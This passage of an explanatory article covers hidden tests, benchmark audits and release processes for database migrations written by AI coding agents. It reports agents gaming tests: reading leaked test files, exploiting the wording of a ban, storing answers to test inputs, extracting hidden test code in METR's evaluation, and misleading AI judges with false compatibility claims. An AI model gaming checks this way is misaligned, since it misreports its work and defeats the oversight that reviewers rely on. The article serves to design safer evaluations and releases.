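| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

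The figures from runs without a warning are weak evidence of cheating. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid reading them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to do the task again without them. The recording program also counts files that an agent opens by accident and misses cheating that doesn't involve the folder.

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because a company can't forbid a leak it doesn't know about. Even a precise ban left loopholes. In one run, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then wrote in its reasoning that the instruction only prohibited reading them. As with production passwords, keeping the files off the agent's machine is safer than telling the agent not to open them.

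### What hidden tests add

Hidden tests can also reveal unfinished work when no agent has cheated. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data-format reader to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined features that the task description required. For a SQL database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test might use all three in one query.

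The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on them than on the visible tests, depending on how the researchers organised repeated attempts. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program size is only a rough guide to the gap, accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the researchers' fitted trend. More attempts did not reliably close the gap.

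Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored answers to the test inputs. But building each feature correctly and failing to connect them is an ordinary mistake. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. For the booking service, the distinction hardly affects the release decision, because a migration that fails on unseen accounts should not reach production in either case.

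*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests only slightly improved the detection of cheating, while a language model that judged the agents' work was very good at detecting clear cases. But the tasks were short programming problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, similar judges caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where some accepted an agent's claim that wrong behaviour preserved compatibility with older code. A judge that looks for cheating may also miss an honest error that a hidden test would catch.

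### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it isn't the time the model spends running. A model with an 11-hour horizon might finish an 11-hour human task in 20 minutes.

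The result depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model had exploited a fault in the test environment or used a forbidden method:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks measure reliably |

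METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it may not have done. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which makes the middle estimate extremely uncertain.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

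Hidden tests have to stay hidden while they run, because a migration is code and can read or change the expected counts if they are in the same database. The booking service's release process can save the counts in a file outside the database and run the migration under a role that can access only the fresh copy of the database. The agent can then influence the comparison only through the data its migration produces.

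### When the tests are wrong

A test that an agent can't change may still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified had seemed unusually reliable because three software engineers had reviewed every problem before OpenAI included it. In an audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, which OpenAI divides as follows:

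- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that the task didn't specify. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so many correct solutions failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One task described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- In 5.1%, there were other problems.

The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because a model often failed them, which makes faulty tests more likely. The rate implies about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and there may be more among the problems outside the audit.

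OpenAI also found that some of the problems and solutions were in models' training data. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning included the idea that a later version of the software might have added the parameter. Keeping a test out of an agent's reach may therefore not hide it if the test was once public.

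OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, classifies 15% to 24% of the cases as unsolvable. For 9.4% of the tasks, the most common complaint from the engineers who reviewed them for OpenAI was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

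A hidden test for the booking service could easily be too strict. If it requires the oldest account in each group to survive, it will reject a sound migration that keeps the most recently used one. Unless the task says which account to keep, the test should check only that one account remains in each group and that no booking has moved to another address. Before using the tests on the agent's work, a colleague can check for this mistake by running two different correct migrations through them.

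Agents also need a way to dispute a visible test. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, presumably because models sometimes gave up on problems they could have solved. For a company, an unnecessary question usually does less harm than a migration written to satisfy a mistaken test.

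### Feedback without the hidden tests

Hiding tests takes useful information away from the agent. In *ImpossibleBench*, models did worse on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks when they couldn't see the tests, but read-only access restored their performance.

The agent doesn't need the release tests for most of its work. It can write its own tests and run the team's visible ones as often as it likes, and the team can use a hidden set to decide whether the change goes any further. The visible tests should cover every requirement the team can express in an example. The hidden tests should apply those same requirements to different data, so that an agent that has done the work properly doesn't fail because of a new requirement.

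More feedback can also encourage cheating. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and reported the failed tests after each submission. This raised the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions from 33% to 38%.

When a hidden test fails, the company can choose how much to tell the agent. Ten replies of "pass" or "fail" can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities, but a single error message that includes the test data and the expected answer can reveal the whole test. A useful compromise is to name the broken requirement, for example "some bookings no longer belong to the right customer", without identifying the accounts.

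The agent can then reproduce the fault with made-up accounts on its own database. If the failure reveals a case the team had forgotten, such as addresses that differ only in capitalization, a colleague can add an example to the visible tests and write a hidden test with different customers.

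## How a tested change reaches production

Once the agent's migration has passed the hidden tests, the booking service still has to run it on 200,000 real customer records. The agent should hand over the migration file and its tests, and the company should discard the agent's database. That database may contain leftover test rows or a column from a failed attempt, and nobody can tell by looking at it which of the agent's commands production needs. A colleague can read the migration file, compare it with an earlier version and run it again on a fresh copy of the database.

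Saving a change in a file also separates writing it from applying it. The agent can write the SQL without a production password, and the program that later runs the SQL doesn't need a language model.

### The steps of a release

Suppose that staff have first asked the couples who share an email address for separate ones. That leaves 1,000 duplicate accounts, which have 2,800 bookings between them. The release then goes as follows:

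1. Generate: the agent writes the migration and its tests and submits them as a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the project's shared code.
2. Rerun: a release process that the agent can't edit makes a new masked copy of production and runs the file there.
3. Inspect the difference: the process compares the schema and the main row counts before and after.
4. Review: a colleague reads the SQL and the comparison, then approves that exact version.
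5. Back up: the process makes a backup that the agent has no credentials to delete.
6. Apply: the process fetches the production password and runs the approved file.
7. Verify: the process checks the live data, and somebody watches the application for errors.

The third step helps a tired reviewer most. This is what the comparison would show for two of the agent's earlier attempts:

| | Before | Delete the duplicates | Merge the duplicates |
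|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 200,000 | 199,000 | 199,000 |
| Bookings | 720,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Bookings without a customer | 4,960 | 7,760 | 4,960 |

A reviewer might miss one faulty line of SQL but would probably ask about 2,800 bookings that no longer have a customer. The comparison doesn't replace reading the file, though. *Production-safe migrations*, a lesson from an online programming course, tells reviewers to read the SQL because comparing schemas can't show that a command will lock a table.

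The approved file also has to be the one that runs. According to Prisma's *Applying a migration*, Prisma 8 stores a hash of each migration and refuses to run one whose files no longer match it. This catches stray edits, but anyone who can recompile the migration can generate a new, valid hash. Developers edit a TypeScript file, which Prisma compiles into the operations it runs, but Prisma doesn't yet check that the two still match when applying a migration. A reviewer who reads only the TypeScript could approve something different from what runs.

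Only the release process should have the production password. In an example from Prisma, a GitHub job uses a database address stored as a secret to apply new migrations whenever somebody adds them to the main branch. Anyone who can merge into that branch can therefore change production, so the agent must not be able to merge into it or edit the job. On GitHub, anyone who can push a branch can normally write a job that uses the repository's secrets, unless the team restricts those secrets to a protected environment.

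### When a reviewer approves a destructive migration

An approved migration can do as much damage as a command the agent runs itself, so isolating the development database might seem only to delay the damage until the next release.

This is true of mistakes in the design of a change. If the agent keeps the wrong account from each pair, and neither the tests nor the reviewer catches the mistake, customers will lose bookings. But most of the accidents described earlier were not design mistakes. Nobody at PocketOS would have approved a file that deleted the production volume. The command ran because an agent could send it straight to a live system, which isolation prevents. Faulty migrations can still occur, but they are submitted as files with a measured result attached, so somebody can reject them before they run.

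Tools can direct a reviewer's attention to riskier changes. Madden writes that Prisma 8 labels every operation as additive, widening, data or destructive, so a release process could require a second reviewer for some labels. The "destructive" label alone is a poor guide. In Prisma's sample output, a step that makes a column required gets a warning even though it deletes no rows, while a step that rewrites existing rows gets none. The agent's second migration caused damage by deleting rows, so the booking service should require careful review of data operations too.

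### What a copy of the database leaves out

A migration can succeed in rehearsal on a copy and still fail at release. *Rehearsing on a Neon preview branch*, from the same course, warns that a successful run doesn't show whether the migration will stall when it competes with live writes, or whether it wrote the correct data.

Production may also contain rows that did not exist when the team made the copy. Suppose the booking service has since let hotel staff open accounts for guests who have no email address, and 40 such accounts now exist. The agent's third migration groups accounts by address, and PostgreSQL puts all the missing addresses in one group, so the migration would merge 40 strangers into one account. The unique index would not raise an error, because it ignores missing values. Rerunning the migration on a copy made that morning would show 39 more deletions than expected.

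A schema change that was instant on the agent's copy can block queries on a busy production database. Adding an empty column to the customers table takes milliseconds, but PostgreSQL needs a lock that conflicts even with reads. If a report has been reading the table for ten minutes, the command waits for the report to finish, every later query on the table waits behind the command, and customers can't log in. Setting `lock_timeout` to two seconds cancels the command if it can't get the lock in that time, and the release process can try again later.

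A company with several servers usually updates them one after another, so old and new versions of the application use the same database for a few minutes. If the migration has removed a column that the old version reads, customers whose requests reach that version get errors. The same errors occur if the company later has to go back to the old version.

A tool may drop a column that the developer only wanted to rename. Prisma warns that renaming a field in version 6 produces a migration that creates a new column and drops the old one, along with its data. Tests may not detect the loss on a development database with a few invented rows. In *Deploy requests now alert on potential unwanted changes*, Coutermarsh says that PlanetScale, a database host, now warns users about this kind of loss before a schema change goes live.

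### The booking migration in five releases

For changes that could break running code, Netlify, a web hosting company, recommends a method called expand and contract. The team adds the new structure beside the old one, moves the data, and removes the old structure only when no code uses it. The booking service could divide its migration like this:

| Release | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
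| 1. Add | An empty column, `merged_into`, and a table, `booking_moves` | Remove both |
| 2. Switch | The application sends anyone who logs in to a merged account to the surviving one, and refuses new registrations under an existing address | Restore the old version |
| 3. Move | A script marks the duplicates and moves their bookings, 100 accounts at a time | Use `booking_moves` to return them |
| 4. Enforce | A unique index covers every account that isn't marked as merged | Remove the index |
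| 5. Remove | The duplicate accounts and the temporary column disappear | Recover the rows from a backup |

The second release comes before the third because the application has to understand `merged_into` before any row uses it. The script for the third release repeats this transaction until no duplicates remain:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';

CREATE TEMP TABLE batch ON COMMIT DROP AS
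SELECT id AS old_id, kept_id
FROM (
  SELECT id, min(id) OVER (PARTITION BY lower(email)) AS kept_id
  FROM customers
  WHERE email IS NOT NULL AND merged_into IS NULL
) AS active
WHERE id <> kept_id
ORDER BY id
LIMIT 100;

UPDATE customers c
SET merged_into = b.kept_id
FROM batch b
WHERE c.id = b.old_id;

WITH moved AS (
  UPDATE bookings k
  SET customer_id = b.kept_id
  FROM batch b
  WHERE k.customer_id = b.old_id
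  RETURNING k.id, b.old_id, b.kept_id
)
INSERT INTO booking_moves (booking_id, old_customer, new_customer)
SELECT id, old_id, kept_id FROM moved;

COMMIT;
```

Each round reads the current rows, so it also finds duplicates that customers created after the rehearsal. It skips accounts without an address and records where every booking came from.

With only 1,000 duplicates, one transaction would probably have been quick enough. Batches matter more when a migration changes every booking. If rewriting 720,000 bookings in one transaction takes 12 minutes, a customer who tries to change a booking may have to wait almost that long. In batches of 1,000 that take a second each, the work still takes 12 minutes, but nobody waits much more than a second.

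PostgreSQL can build the fourth release's index without blocking writes if the command includes `CONCURRENTLY`, but it doesn't allow this inside a transaction. Prisma describes its runs on PostgreSQL as single transactions, so a team that uses Prisma may have to create this index separately.

Before deleting anything in the last release, the team has to move any bookings that an old copy of the application added to an account after the script marked it as merged. The unique index from the fourth release has a condition on `merged_into`, so PostgreSQL drops the index along with that column. It reports no error, and customers can register twice again. To prevent this, the team has to build a second unique index without that condition before dropping the column.

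Verifying the change in production needs different checks from those used on the copy. The agent's test compared the number of bookings at each address before and after, but on the live site each new booking changes that number. The release process can instead check facts that should always hold, such as that no booking belongs to an account marked as merged.

### Reversing a schema and recovering data

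Prisma's *Rollbacks and recovery* points out that people use "rollback" for two problems. If a migration fails partway, the team has to find the cause, fix it and run the migration again. If it succeeds but the change was wrong, the team has to write another migration that restores the earlier schema.

Neither brings back deleted data. Prisma's *Generating down migrations* notes that a down script restores only the schema. If the booking service drops a column of special requests and later reverses that migration, the column comes back empty.

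Restoring the whole database would erase the bookings made since the migration, so it is usually better to restore the backup on a separate server and copy only the missing rows into production. Under *Data Loss and Recovery from Migrations and Rollback*, the guidance for the online learning platform Open edX, developers first release code that no longer uses a column and remove the column later. If they have to roll back, they reverse the migration and then recover the removed data as a separate step.

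How far back a database can be restored depends on the host and the plan. Replit's *Data recovery* lists 7 days of history for production databases on the Core plan and 28 on the Pro and Teams plans. A company that noticed a wrong merge after three weeks would be too late to restore on the cheaper Core plan. Restoring a database on Replit doesn't roll back the application's code, which the user has to do separately. Prisma's own hosted database can't yet be restored to a chosen moment, but Prisma plans to add this in November 2026.

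### Merging a branch after production has changed

Customers keep changing production data after the agent makes its branch, so copying the branch's contents into production may not be simpler than running the migration again, even if the branch already contains the right data. Merging code poses the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because only a few programmers change the code and they record each change. Thousands of customers who don't know the branch exists may have changed the production data.

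Suppose that booking 5001 belongs to customer 103, a duplicate of customer 101. On its branch, the agent moves the booking to customer 101. Meanwhile customer 103 gives the trip to a friend, and an employee transfers the booking to customer 212:

| Version of booking 5001 | Customer number |
|---|---|
| When the agent created its branch | 103 |
| In production now | 212 |
| On the agent's branch | 101 |

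Copying the branch over production would take the trip away from the friend. Dolt compares all three versions and finds that both sides have changed the same cell to different values. According to DoltHub's *Conflicts*, Dolt then reports a conflict and waits for a decision. The user can keep either side's value or enter another. DoltHub's *Resolving conflicts on the web* (2025) describes a web version in which a user could choose only one side for a whole table, which would settle every conflict among the bookings in favor of that side.

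When two branches change different cells of the same row, Dolt keeps both changes. DoltHub's *Cell-level Three-way Merge in Dolt* (2020) gives the example of a US state whose population changes on one branch and whose capital changes on the other. This is less safe when the values are related. If a guest moves the arrival date to 13 May in production and the agent's branch moves the departure date to 12 May, the merged booking ends before it begins, but Dolt reports no conflict. Dolt does check foreign keys, however. If customer 103 makes a new booking after the agent has deleted that account on its branch, Dolt won't commit the merged data until somebody repairs the booking.

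Replaying the migration avoids both problems with customer 103. The file contains a rule for moving bookings, and PostgreSQL applies it to the current rows. Booking 5001 stays with the friend, because customer 212 has no duplicate, and the new booking moves to customer 101 with the others.

Merging is more useful when the changes don't follow a rule. If an agent has read 300 hotel descriptions and corrected each one differently, a file that repeats the work would have to list all 300 new texts. A team using PostgreSQL can still avoid overwriting newer edits by having each command check that the old text is unchanged before replacing it. *BranchBench* describes Dolt as the only production system in its comparison that fully supports both merging and comparing branches.

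Schemas can also change in the meantime. In an example from Prisma's *Ship risky schema changes without a shared staging database*, Alice's migration reaches the staging database first, and Prisma 8 won't run Bob's because he wrote it for the earlier schema. Bob has to plan his migration again. Replanning is easy if he is only adding a column, but if the migration moves data, he also has to rehearse it again.

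### What Replit, Netlify and Prisma do now

The three companies' documentation describes quite different arrangements:

| | Replit | Netlify | Prisma 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's access to production | Read-only, through a replica | None from an agent run, which gets its own branch | Whatever the address it receives allows |
| What carries the change | The difference between two schemas | Migration files | Migration files |
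| Rehearsal | Optional preview on a migrated copy of production | Automatic, on a branch | Left to the team |
| What triggers the change | The user's approval when publishing | A new production release | A command, usually in a release process |

Replit now states that its agent can't modify the production database, a much stronger rule than the freeze Lemkin tried to impose in 2025. The agent can still affect production through the schema it builds in development. When the user publishes the application, Replit works out the structural changes, warns about any that could remove data, and applies the changes after the user approves. If a column has been renamed and the user doesn't confirm the rename, Replit deletes the old column's data.

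Publishing would apply only part of the booking service's migration. Replit lists tables, columns, indexes and constraints among the things that publishing changes, but moving rows from one account to another is none of these. Publishing would therefore try to create the unique index in production before the accounts had been merged, and the index would fail. The company would first have to merge the accounts in some other way.

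Netlify runs migration files, so it can also merge a branch's database changes into production. It applies the migrations just before a new version of the site goes live, and a failed migration stops the release. If automatic publishing is on, merging a pull request starts this process, so the person who merges it is also approving the database change. Separate branches protect production while an agent is working on its branch, but not from a faulty migration that somebody merges, so Netlify's claim that they make it safe for agents to "ship work end-to-end" is only partly true. Each branch also starts as a copy of production data, so the agent may see real customers' details.

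Netlify's protection depends partly on agents following instructions. The skills.sh copy of *Netlify Database*, an instruction file for agents, tells them never to change a schema through a direct connection, but an agent with the connection details can ignore that rule.

Prisma leaves more of the checking to the team. Its documentation recommends checking the files, previewing which migrations will run and then applying them, but the final command runs destructive operations without a confirmation prompt. An automatic rehearsal on a disposable copy is "not built yet". In July 2026 Madden announced a service that would rehearse a migration on a copy of production and make a backup before a real run. With this service, neither the agent nor its user would need the production password. In September, Prisma still described the rehearsal as something it could add.

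The same documentation suggests telling a coding agent to "Check migration status against staging and apply whatever is pending." This is convenient but gives the agent write access to a database that colleagues share. The agent could instead list the pending migrations and leave the release process to apply them.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

All of these arrangements depend on somebody reading the change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technical chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. After accounting for other changes that affected everyone, they more cautiously estimate that the tools raised the number by a factor of about 1.5.

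Review did not grow at the same rate. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the total number of changes grew 3.1 times while the share without human review rose from 11% to 32%, the number without human review rose about ninefold. Reviewers wrote more reviews with comments in total than before, but spread them over many more changes.

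The share of pull requests that developers merged and the share that reversed earlier changes both stayed roughly flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects. A flat merge rate is weak evidence of stable quality if approval has become easier. Reversals are an especially poor measure for migrations, because reversing the code does not by itself restore deleted rows.

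Studies of other projects differ on how much review AI-written changes get and how quickly they merge. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments than people's did, although they merged faster on average. A study by He and colleagues, which instead compared changes of similar size by the same developer, found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

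Reviewers may also be paying less attention to everyone's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both AI-assisted and other pull requests. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap.

None of these studies looks at migrations separately, and a company can review them more closely than other changes. At the booking service, the 104 hours a year estimated earlier for checking database changes come to about 25 minutes a working day, or 50 if the agents' output doubles. Splitting every migration into five releases would multiply that time, but most migrations only add something and need a single release. The company could let an automated reviewer approve corrections to a web page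 and still have a person read every migration. If migrations pile up, they should wait in the queue until somebody has time to read them.
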